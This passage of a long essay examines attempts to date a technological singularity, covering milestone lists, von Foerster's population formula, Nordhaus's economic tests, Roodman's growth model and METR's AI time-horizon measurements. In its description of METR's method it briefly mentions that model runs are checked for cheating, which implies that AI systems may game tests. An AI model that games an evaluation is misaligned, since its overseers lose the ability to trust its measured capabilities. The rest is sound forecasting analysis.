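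He also counts clusters of achievements as single milestones, which makes the test even looser, because a forecaster could probably assemble such a cluster in any decade. He suggests that the 2033 milestone could combine achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering with a human mission to Mars, much as his 1900 milestone combines physics, radio, electricity, cars and aeroplanes.

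He later seems to have found a new milestone in AI, which *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists alongside the internet among the six most recent milestones. If we date the AI milestone to 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, it came 27 years after the previous one. That is 13 years later than the exponential predicted and 11 years earlier than the logistic predicted, so neither curve predicted the date well.

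There is little evidence for choosing one curve over the other. Modis says they fit about equally well except at the last point, where the exponential is too high. The exponential puts the next milestone after 1950 about 29 years later, around 1979, but his list has nothing until 1995. Kurzweil's chart has the personal computer in that gap. If Modis had included it, most of his evidence for an S-curve would have disappeared. He may have had good reasons to leave it out, but a forecast of several centuries of slowing change should not depend on a judgment about whether the personal computer was as important as the printing press.

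### How to get a singularity from any list

Modis also raised the deeper problem that people know more about recent events than distant ones, so fewer events stand out the further back they look. He conceded that this alone could explain the pattern of his milestones, in which case there may be no acceleration on the largest scale. He says he got this passage into print only over his editor's vehement objections.

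Suppose two writers, one working in 1800 and the other in 2000, each choose events so that every event is half as far from their own present as the one before. The table shows the years they would choose.

| Years before the present | Years to the next event | Writer in 1800 | Writer in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 800 | 200 | 400 |
| 800 | 400 | 1000 | 1200 |
| 400 | 200 | 1400 | 1600 |
| 200 | 100 | 1600 | 1800 |
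| 100 | 50 | 1700 | 1900 |

The interval after each event is always half of the event's distance from the present, so

rate = 2 ÷ (present − year)

This is a perfect hyperbola that becomes infinite in the writer's own time, so a writer in 1800 would date the singularity to 1800. Its constant is 2, close to Korotayev's 2.054 for Modis's list.

The hyperbola would also fit 27 random dates well, typically with an R² of about 0.96, if each date were equally likely to fall in any tenfold stretch of time before the present. Modis's milestones are more evenly spaced than such random dates, partly because of how he made the list.

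Most of his sources cover only part of history because specialists wrote them. A palaeontologist's list and a historian's list may each have a dozen entries, even though the first covers 500 million years and the second 5,000. Merging them gives about as many events from the last few thousand years as from the last few hundred million.

Modis then grouped the events into periods of equal length on a logarithmic scale, which makes the periods very long in the distant past and short in recent times. One of his milestones contains the Cambrian explosion and the first trees, insects and reptiles, which appeared over more than 200 million years, while the aeroplane and the transistor, 44 years apart, belong to separate milestones.

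The fit uses only the events' dates, so it doesn't depend on what the events are. Some printed versions of the list date agriculture to 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire to only 11,000 years ago. Korotayev takes this for a misprint and swaps the two events, which doesn't change the curve.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern in human history alone. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he wrote that the intervals between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years have shrunk exponentially and seem to reach zero within a few decades. He measured the intervals in human lifetimes of 80 years, with each half as long as the one before, and allowed an error of about 10% in each date. But he also wondered whether the pattern only reflected how people remember the past. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he suggested that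 individuals and history books may give equal amounts of memory to ever longer periods as they go further back. This would explain why there have always been prophets who thought the end was near.

### Whether the singularity is always near

The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that inventions as important as agriculture or the telephone should now be arriving about a week apart. Kelly built on this in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, arguing that someone drawing the same chart in 1800, or in any other year, would have concluded that the singularity was happening then.

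Kurzweil replied that Drum's extension was "utterly invalid", because the chart shows time before the present on a logarithmic scale. He is right. Such a scale has no zero, so the line can approach the present but never extend into the future. For the same reason, nobody can read a future date off the chart. Kurzweil accepts this too, and says that the charts show only that change has sped up. His date of 2045 therefore has to come from his forecasts for computing, even though the chart is called "Countdown to Singularity".

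Kelly's argument also assumes, without saying so, that an observer in 1800 would have chosen his own milestones and divided the eighteenth century as finely as Modis divided the twentieth. Otherwise the observer would not have placed the singularity in his own time. A series of events that converges on 2029 still converges on 2029 if we cut it off in 1800. If the constant stays at about 2, the milestones on Modis's list that people could have known by 1800 give a singularity around 2100. The assumption seems likely to hold, since the inventions of the observer's own time would have impressed him more than they impress us, but we would need lists made long ago to check it.

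Korotayev mentions an early calculation by the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 dated a singularity in human history to 1921 in one version and 2025 in another. Kelly would expect the first date from someone writing in 1909, while the second agrees well with the modern fits.

### The case for independent lists

The best defence of the milestone method is that different people's lists give the same result, but Kurzweil's fifteen lists are not very good evidence for this. Modis says that only twelve of the fifteen he used were independent. One came to him without dates, which he added himself, and another consisted of his own guesses.

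Korotayev has a better case, because Modis and Panov did not know about each other's work and had no sources in common. Modis used only works by Western scientists in English, while 27 of Panov's 30 sources were in Russian. Their lists also differ considerably, and few of Modis's ten milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago match Panov's seven. Korotayev had many complaints about both lists and says he began to take them seriously only after finding that almost the same formula fitted each.

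This is good evidence that neither man chose his events to produce a particular curve. But Modis and Panov published within a few years of each other, so they looked back from almost the same present. If people generally remember recent history in more detail, both lists would reflect that, whatever books they had read. The differences between the lists may even make this explanation more likely. Different events could produce the same curve because history really accelerated or because both men favored recent events, and we can't determine which from lists made in the same decade.

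A measure of change that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what is important would be more useful. Researchers have tried to date a singularity from one such measure, world population.

### Doomsday in November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in the journal Science with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. As IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) explains, they used 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. They argued that humans can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster than a small one instead of running out of resources. Their formula, in billions of people, was

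population = 179 ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The formula becomes infinite at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. The paper warned that our great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve. Some readers took it as a joke about the population fears of the time, but von Foerster did propose a remedy. According to Dotyk's *Slavný vědec před 60 lety stanovil konec lidstva na rok 2026*, he wanted to tax families with more than two children.

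The table compares the formula with the actual population. It also includes Korotayev's simplified version, 215 ÷ (2027 − year). All figures are in billions.

| Year | Actual population | Original formula | Korotayev's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 1990 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 2000 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| 2010 | 7.0 | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| 2020 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 30.7 |

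For about thirty years the formula was very accurate. During the 1970s and 1980s it was closer than many projections by demographers. In 2000 it was still only about 11% too high, but by 2020 it gave more than three times the actual population.

Korotayev says the population began to leave the curve in the early 1970s, while IBTimes UK puts the break at around 1993. Part of the difference comes from the two versions of the formula, and part from the fact that the growth rate fell below the curve before the total did. On a hyperbola, the percentage growth rate has to keep rising. The original formula requires growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 14% in 2020. In the 1960s the population was growing by more than 2% a year, faster than the formula required. Growth then slowed, and during the 1970s it fell below the required rate. But by then the population was larger than the formula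 predicted, so the total did not drop below the formula until the mid-1990s. Anyone who compared only the totals would have noticed the failure about twenty years late.

Population growth has since been roughly linear. The United Nations figures that Dotyk quotes imply that the world added one billion people between 1998 and 2010, and the next billion also took about twelve years. Under von Foerster's formula, the population would grow from eight to nine billion in less than three years.

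Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains why the population forecast failed. Population had grown so fast because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, not because parents were having more children. As fewer children died, parents chose to have smaller families, especially once they moved to cities and had access to contraception. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

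Von Foerster's formula had several advantages over the milestone lists. It didn't require anyone to judge which events were important, population growth really had accelerated, and Korotayev's version of the formula fits the population from 1000 to 1970 with an R² of 0.996. Better technology had led to larger populations for most of that time, but nobody could have predicted from the population figures up to 1960 how many children parents would want once most children survived.

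## Dating by economic growth data

Economic output also grew faster and faster for most of history, and using it doesn't require choosing which events were important. Unlike population, it reflects how much people produce with their technology. If computers make firms and workers more productive, output should rise, however long the computers took to spread. A forecaster who uses output therefore needs no separate estimate of adoption, which partly answers the objection that computing capacity doesn't measure how much computers are used.

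Economic growth data is only a partial answer, because official figures miss much of the benefit of free services and count the construction of a data centre as output even if its computers later stand idle.

A forecaster also has to decide how much growth would count as a singularity. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year and doubles in about 23 years. The economist William Nordhaus set the threshold at 20% a year, which means doubling in under four years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses 30%, which means doubling in under three years.

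### A fast sector in a slow economy

Fast progress in computing need not bring the economy anywhere near those rates. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), the economist John Quiggin dismissed most of Kurzweil's book but took its appeal to Moore's law seriously. He pointed out that a thousandfold improvement in computing over twenty years could have two very different results. Computers might do mostly what they do already, at almost no cost, while the rest of the economy carried on as before. Or digital technology might take over one industry after another and speed each of them up. It had already taken over communications, where he estimated that productivity growth jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990.

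A sector's contribution to total growth is roughly its share of the economy times its own growth rate. If computing makes up 2% of the economy and grows by 50% a year, it adds one percentage point to total growth. If its share falls to 0.2%, it adds a tenth of a point at the same growth rate.

Whether the share rises or falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage increase in how much people buy when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price of computing falls by 30% a year, and people start by spending $2 on it for every $98 on other things. After ten years, the $2 shrinks to 34 cents if the elasticity is 0.5 and grows to about $12 if it is 1.5. Only an elasticity very close to 1 keeps the share steady, so Quiggin called steady growth a knife-edge. He thought the true elasticity was a bit above 1, though he was unsure how likely the faster future was.

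When he reposted a longer version of the argument in *Singularity review repost* (2012), a commenter, JW Mason, objected to the measurements. Between 2001 and 2011 the dollar value of America's stock of computers rose by just 3%, while the official index of their quantity rose by 133%. Almost all of that increase came from statisticians counting a better machine as several older ones. If people spend the same amount on the same number of machines every year, this adjustment makes the price fall and the quantity rise by matching amounts, so the measured elasticity is 1 regardless of how much buyers value the improvement. The total value of business equipment and software rose by 39% over the decade, so computers became a smaller share of it. Mason concluded that there would be no singularity. His conclusion was reasonable given those ten years of data, but AI developers began buying computers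 in enormous numbers soon afterwards.

### How easily computing replaces other inputs

Quiggin's argument concerns what people buy. Economists ask a similar question about production, and the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution. If an input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, the elasticity is the percentage by which firms raise the amount they use of the first relative to the second. The usual formula, known as a CES function because it keeps this elasticity constant, is

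Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, C is computing, L is everything else (mostly labour), a is the weight of computing, and σ is the elasticity. The table shows how output changes as computing grows if a is 0.1, both inputs start at 1, and L stays fixed. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes C^0.1 × L^0.9.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 1,000 times the computing | Output with a million times | Computing's share of income after a millionfold increase |
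|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.11 | almost 0% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10% |
| 1.25 | 3.7 | 95 | 64% |
| 2 | 16.5 | 10,200 | 99% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited computing raises output by only 11%, because the other inputs limit production. At an elasticity of 2, a millionfold increase in computing raises output about 10,000 times. The effect of a hardware trend on output therefore depends on the elasticity, which data on computing power alone cannot show.

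As the last column shows, computing's share of income rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, long before output changes dramatically. National accounts record shares of income, so economists can look now for signs of which case holds.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, did this for the United States. He had circulated a version of the paper since 2015. In his main simulation, the amount of labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity between the two is 1.25. Since labour doesn't grow,

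growth of output = capital's share × (10% + growth of the capital stock)

When capital's share is 40% and the capital stock grows by 3% a year, output grows by 5.2%. Faster growth funds more investment, which makes the stock grow faster. Capital's share also rises, because the elasticity is above 1. When the share reaches 80% and the stock is growing by 15% a year, output grows by 20%. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

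In the long run, this model produces a double exponential like Kurzweil's. Output never becomes infinite, so Nordhaus needed the 20% threshold to date a singularity.

He derived six signs that an economy is on this path and checked them against American data, mostly up to about 2014.

| Sign | What he found | Result | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, with studies on both sides | Ambiguous | None |
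| Productivity growth rising | Peaked in the 1950s, much slower since 1970 | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio falling slowly | Negative | None |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising slowly, though computers' part had slipped | Positive | More than 100 years away |
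| Fast productivity growth hidden by bad measurement | No sign of it in industries that use computers | Negative | None |

The last test addresses the common complaint that official statistics overlook the digital boom. Nordhaus accepted that they understate progress in goods such as mobile phones. But if statisticians were underestimating improvements in the computers that other industries buy, those industries would appear to produce more from the same inputs, and on the whole they didn't. According to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, he also expected cheaper capital and faster wage growth, but found capital prices falling slowly and wage growth slowing. Wages should rise in his model because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, even as workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

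Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near. His tests are a clear improvement on hardware forecasts because they could have contradicted this conclusion, and two of them partly did. His date of about 2100 is less reliable. He started with a capital share of about 40% and calculated when it would reach 80% if it rose by 0.47 percentage points a year. At the slower pace since 1990, 0.2 points a year, the rise would take about 200 years instead of 85.

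His own model also predicts that the share should rise faster as capital accumulates, rather than in a straight line. Assume that the share starts at 40% and initially rises at the recent pace, that the elasticity is 1.25, and that the economy invests a constant part of its output. If the capital stock at first grows by 3% a year after losing 5% to wear, the share reaches 80% after about 64 years, around 2080. That is only about twenty years earlier than the straight-line estimate. But a rising capital share can have other causes, such as housing or the way statisticians treat the self-employed, in which case neither date is meaningful.

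The elasticity is a deeper problem. The estimates Nordhaus reviewed ran from about 0.7 for American manufacturing to 1.25 for whole economies, a range that includes both an economy that gains little from computing and one whose growth takes off. The estimates also come from existing technology, such as forklifts and spreadsheets, so they are a poor guide to what happens if software can do a whole job.

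*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which producers accumulate data as they work, and the data let machines take over more tasks. In Nordhaus's model, by contrast, capital improves at a fixed rate set outside the economy. Data or capital alone can produce only finite growth, but together they can make output infinite in finite time. This can happen even if capital and labour are poor substitutes at any given moment, because machines eventually take over the tasks that were holding production back. If that is right, a measured elasticity below 1 would not rule out a later explosion, and Nordhaus's first test would be much less informative. The model describes what could happen under certain conditions and does not give a date.

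*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains the mechanism. Firms can increase the number of machines per worker but not the number of human brains per worker, so growth accelerates sharply if computers can do everything brains do. The paper treats such an acceleration as possible, although energy, cooling or the limits of chip miniaturization could slow it, and rules out infinite output on physical grounds.

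### What the figures show in 2026

The tests are now worth repeating because Nordhaus's data ended before the AI boom. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* repeats them with indicators based on his six. It uses fixed rules to judge whether, and how strongly, each indicator shows evidence of a takeoff, which makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result. The lab warns that its indicators are consistent with explosive growth but do not prove that it is coming.

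The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were about double that, according to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. If Nordhaus ran his fifth test today, information capital would probably look stronger than it did in 2014.

Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building new data centres had raised American output by about 0.3%. The effect was small because most of the equipment is imported, and imports don't count towards domestic output. Including the accompanying stock market boom brought the total to about 0.6%. All of this is extra demand, which would disappear if firms stopped building and share prices fell. Furman believes AI is also starting to make the economy more productive, but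 calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Others are more doubtful. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* estimated that American productivity grew by about 1.9% in 2025, just below its long-run average. Output grew by 2.2% while employers added few workers, but the gap between output growth and job growth has been that wide in nearly a third of years since 1950, so it isn't necessarily a sign of automation. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* found that growth in labour input had slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year compared with 2013–2019, while output kept growing at nearly its old pace. Growth in capital input slowed too, which would be odd if firms were replacing workers with machines. After a downturn, firms also tend to cut surplus paid hours, which raises output per hour without any new technology.

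In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve also found small effects on productivity so far, and thought its recent pickup probably had causes that predate generative AI. So Nordhaus's most important test, rising productivity growth, still gives no clear sign of a singularity. The gains from AI may come only after firms reorganize, as the gains from electric motors did, so this isn't evidence that AI is weak.

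Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, distinguish AI's capabilities from economic growth. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Growth of 4.5% a year, which doubles the economy in about 16 years, would be extraordinary for a rich country but still far below Nordhaus's threshold.

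### Extrapolating output itself

Some researchers extrapolate from the record of world output without modeling what drives growth. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson described two million years of output as three periods of roughly exponential growth, each far faster than the last. The economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industrialization. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period before the next began. Hanson thought this pattern weakly suggested that a new period might begin within a century, with a doubling time of days or weeks.

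The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* quotes a later version in which he expects growth to speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, as in the two earlier transitions, so that the economy doubles "in somewhere from a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by those factors instead gives three weeks to three months. If the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth.

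Growth of a few hundredfold takes eight or nine doublings, or 120 to 135 years at the industrial pace. The next period should therefore start between 2020 and 2035 if the count begins in 1900, or between 2070 and 2085 if it begins in 1950. Industry took over gradually, so neither starting point is clearly wrong.

The speed of the next growth period is no easier to estimate. The Foresight essay accepts Hanson's pattern but points out that the speedup factor fell from 250 at the first transition to 60 at the second. If it falls fourfold again, the next factor would be 15, and the economy would double about once a year after a transition in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s. Both this extrapolation and Hanson's fit the record, but so would almost any rule, because the record contains only two transitions.

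In *Finite-Time Singularity in the Dynamics of the World Population, Economic and Financial Indices* (2001), the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette used a smoother curve. They fitted population, world output and stock market indices with formulas that become infinite at a finite date, similar to von Foerster's population equation but with oscillations added. They put the critical time at 2052, give or take ten years, and expected an abrupt change to a new regime instead of infinite wealth. Population growth had peaked around 1970, which they took as a sign that the transition had begun.

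The most careful work of this kind is *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) by David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy. He let random shocks push output up or down, with effects that last, so that his model gives a probability for every future path. Fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, it makes growth speed up as the economy gets larger:

growth rate ∝ output^0.55

Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. In most simulated futures output becomes infinite, and the median date is 2047. Roodman took the result as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run, and didn't expect output to actually become infinite. In a version of the model where production uses up natural resources, the economy can collapse instead.

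| Method | Date | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, capital's share | About 2100, give or take 20 years | Whether the share keeps rising, and why |
| Hanson, growth periods | Within a century of 2000 | Only two past transitions |
| Foresight Institute | 2020s to 2040s | The same, with a different rule |
| Johansen and Sornette | 2052, give or take 10 years | Whether the curve still applies |
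| Roodman | Median 2047 | Future shocks, and whether the curve still applies |

### Ancient data and the missing acceleration

The close agreement between Roodman's date and Johansen and Sornette's is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two estimates rely on much of the same data. No one recorded world output in the year 1, so scholars estimate it by multiplying a guess at population by a guess at income per person, which they usually place near subsistence. For most of the record, estimated output therefore mostly follows population, and its acceleration is largely the acceleration in population that von Foerster had already found.

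Small errors also matter a lot when growth is slow. Suppose the estimates show output rising by 20% between year 1 and year 1000. If the figure for year 1 is 20% too high, output really rose by 44%, and the growth rate was twice as high as estimated. Such an error can change how much growth appears to have sped up in later centuries, and so change the shape of the fitted curve.

Roodman's curve doesn't fit recent data, which are much better than the older data. With an exponent of 0.55 and a date of 2047, and ignoring the random shocks, the curve implies that world output grows by 2.4% in 1970, 3.9% in 2000, 6.5% in 2019 and more than 10% in 2030. Actual growth was faster than the curve implies in the 1960s, at around 5% a year, but much slower in the 2010s, at about 3%.

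The model allows for random shocks to growth, but it treats each year's shock as independent. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion argued that slow periods tend to continue, so forecasters should expect more slow growth and a delay of at least 20 to 40 years. A rough calculation gives a similar delay. If growth was really 3% in 2019 and speeds up with output from there by Roodman's rule, projected output becomes infinite around 2080 instead of 2047.

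Davidson, much like Korotayev, attributes the slowdown to families in richer countries beginning to have fewer children, which broke the feedback between population and ideas. Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. Extending that trend gives an ordinary exponential with no singularity, while extending the trend of the whole 10,000 years gives a date around the middle of this century.

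I find the shorter record a more convincing guide to an economy that still depends on human workers and inventors. It is longer than most records of computing and doesn't rely on guesses. But if AI systems could do the work of people, the old feedback could return without anyone having more children, and the long record would become relevant. The long record suggests how fast growth might then become, but it can't show when AI will be able to replace people.

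### Whether output would give any warning

The main weakness of economic data is that they may show a singularity only once it has begun. Nordhaus hoped his tests would give early warning, and in his own model they would. In the simulation above that starts with a 40% capital share, growth is about 6% after 20 years, 10% after 45 and 20% after 70, so anyone watching capital's share would have decades to notice.

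In Hanson's scenario they would have about three years. Official figures also arrive months late, and ordinary fluctuations hide small changes. Suppose productivity normally grows by 1.5% a year, with random variation of about 1.5 percentage points from one year to the next. If the true rate rises to 2.5%, it takes about nine years for the average growth since the change to be two standard errors above the old rate. A jump to 10% would be obvious within a year, even without a statistical test.

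The delay could be longer if AI first speeds up its own development inside a few laboratories, because economic output would barely change until the resulting products reached customers. Flat productivity figures are therefore good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but they don't help much in estimating how soon it could.

Investment data reflect expectations further into the future, because firms spend money now to earn profits they expect later. Wachter and Wachter estimate how large a productivity boom would justify the investment that forecasters project through 2027. They argue that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. In their model, the boom has to raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. They then allow a 50% chance per year, over two years, of another boom of the same size.

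This measures what the firms' managers believe, if they are acting sensibly. They know more than outsiders about what their newest models can do, so their willingness to risk the company is evidence. But telecommunications companies also borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay optical fibre for traffic that took years to arrive, and several went bankrupt before it did.

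## Dating by AI capability trends and forecasters' judgement

Researchers can also measure AI capabilities directly, without waiting for their effects to appear in economic statistics. The best-known measurements are METR's estimates of how long a task an AI system can complete. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart of these estimates to Moore's law, and forecasters extend it in much the same way.

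### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests AI models on 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a computer can check. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. METR then runs each model on every task six times and checks the runs for cheating.

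Models tend to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which we can write as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage. It doesn't measure how long the model works, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

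The 50% chance is also an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR first put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists most of the horizons in the table. The last horizon in the table comes from METR's May 2026 update.

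| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. To find a model's limit, it needs many tasks that the model fails, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 take people 16 hours or more. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The human times for the longest tasks are also the least reliable, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that they are more often guesses than measurements.

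In November 2026 METR released an updated time horizon chart. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the chart includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the earlier tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

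### From a time horizon to a date

Forecasters turn a time horizon into a date the same way they turn a hardware trend into one. A popular threshold is a month of human work, or about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings.

The doubling time depends on which years the forecaster includes. When METR (2026) recalculated its estimates in January on a larger set of tasks, it found that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At these rates, 3.4 doublings from May 2026 would take about 660, 440 or 300 days, and models would complete half of month-long tasks in early 2028, mid-2027 or early 2027. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used a doubling time of seven months and projected that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

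Forecasters have to estimate the present level of AI capability, whereas hardware forecasters can find their starting point in a price list. A working month was 4.3 doublings away if the true horizon of Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours, but only 1.6 if it was 55 hours. At 131 days per doubling, these starting points give dates almost a year apart.

The doubling time is more secure than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon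 doubles and the slope of the chart stays the same. The slope would be wrong only if the error grew with the length of the task, for example because METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

However, equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, when horizons doubled about every six months. Between o1 and Opus 4.6, horizons doubled about every three and a half months, even though each doubling was harder. Even if Opus 4.6's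 horizon was only 5.3 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, the later doubling time was under five months, so the easier range doesn't explain why recent progress looks fast.

Measuring capability directly is an improvement on measuring hardware. A time horizon reflects better chips and algorithms as well as bigger budgets, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate the brain's computing power or assume that the software will follow once the hardware exists.

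The threshold is as arbitrary as before, because nobody has shown that something special happens when AI can do a month's work. Raising the threshold to a working year of 2,000 hours delays the date by another 320 to 700 days.

The success rate matters even more. A model that succeeds half the time is valuable when someone can easily check its work and discard the failures, but that success rate would be disastrous in a program that controls a power station. In METR's founding paper, the horizon at 80% success was about a fifth of the horizon at 50%. If the curve has that shape, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon of less than five minutes. The table shows how long it would then take before models could complete month-long tasks.

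| Success rate | Present horizon | Days at 89 per doubling | Days at 131 | Days at 196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 300 | 440 | 660 |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 510 | 750 | 1,120 |
| 99% | 4.6 minutes | 990 | 1,450 | 2,170 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because METR can't measure the time horizon at 99% success without many more very short tasks. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower ones, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace.

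### Test tasks and real work

METR gives people and AI systems the same self-contained instructions, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations or on knowing how a company's software fits together. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee. Someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner.

Real work also has goals that a computer can't check. In METR's follow-up research, AI performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that in the original paper no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which METR considered closer to real work. Those models are now badly out of date, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to current ability, but critics are right that models do worse on messier tasks.

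OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has figures from real work. It estimates how often AI agents complete tasks from the company's own research without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. Both are far below the 16 hours on METR's tests, but the horizon doubled every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tests. At that rate it would reach a working month around May 2029.

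Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looks at the same company's work at 80% success and argues that real-world horizons are far shorter than those in influential forecasts, and that the gap is widening. The percentages in the table partly support this. They imply an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, a doubling time of about 19 months. At that rate, the horizon would take more than 14 years to reach a working month. But if the last figure in the table were 33% instead of 35%, the doubling time would be under eight months. OpenAI's researchers may also have given their agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

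The evidence on judgement is also mixed. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. But in TasteVal, an October test, AI systems ran experiments on eight problems from AI development and interpreted the results. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the human experts' baseline at about a thirtieth of their cost. TasteVal supplied the problems, while METR's models had to decide what was worth testing. AI may be able to investigate a good question but not yet find one, though eight problems are too few to be sure.

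Software may not be typical of other work either. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a forecast for programming can't be used for nursing.

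### How the AI Futures Project makes its forecasts

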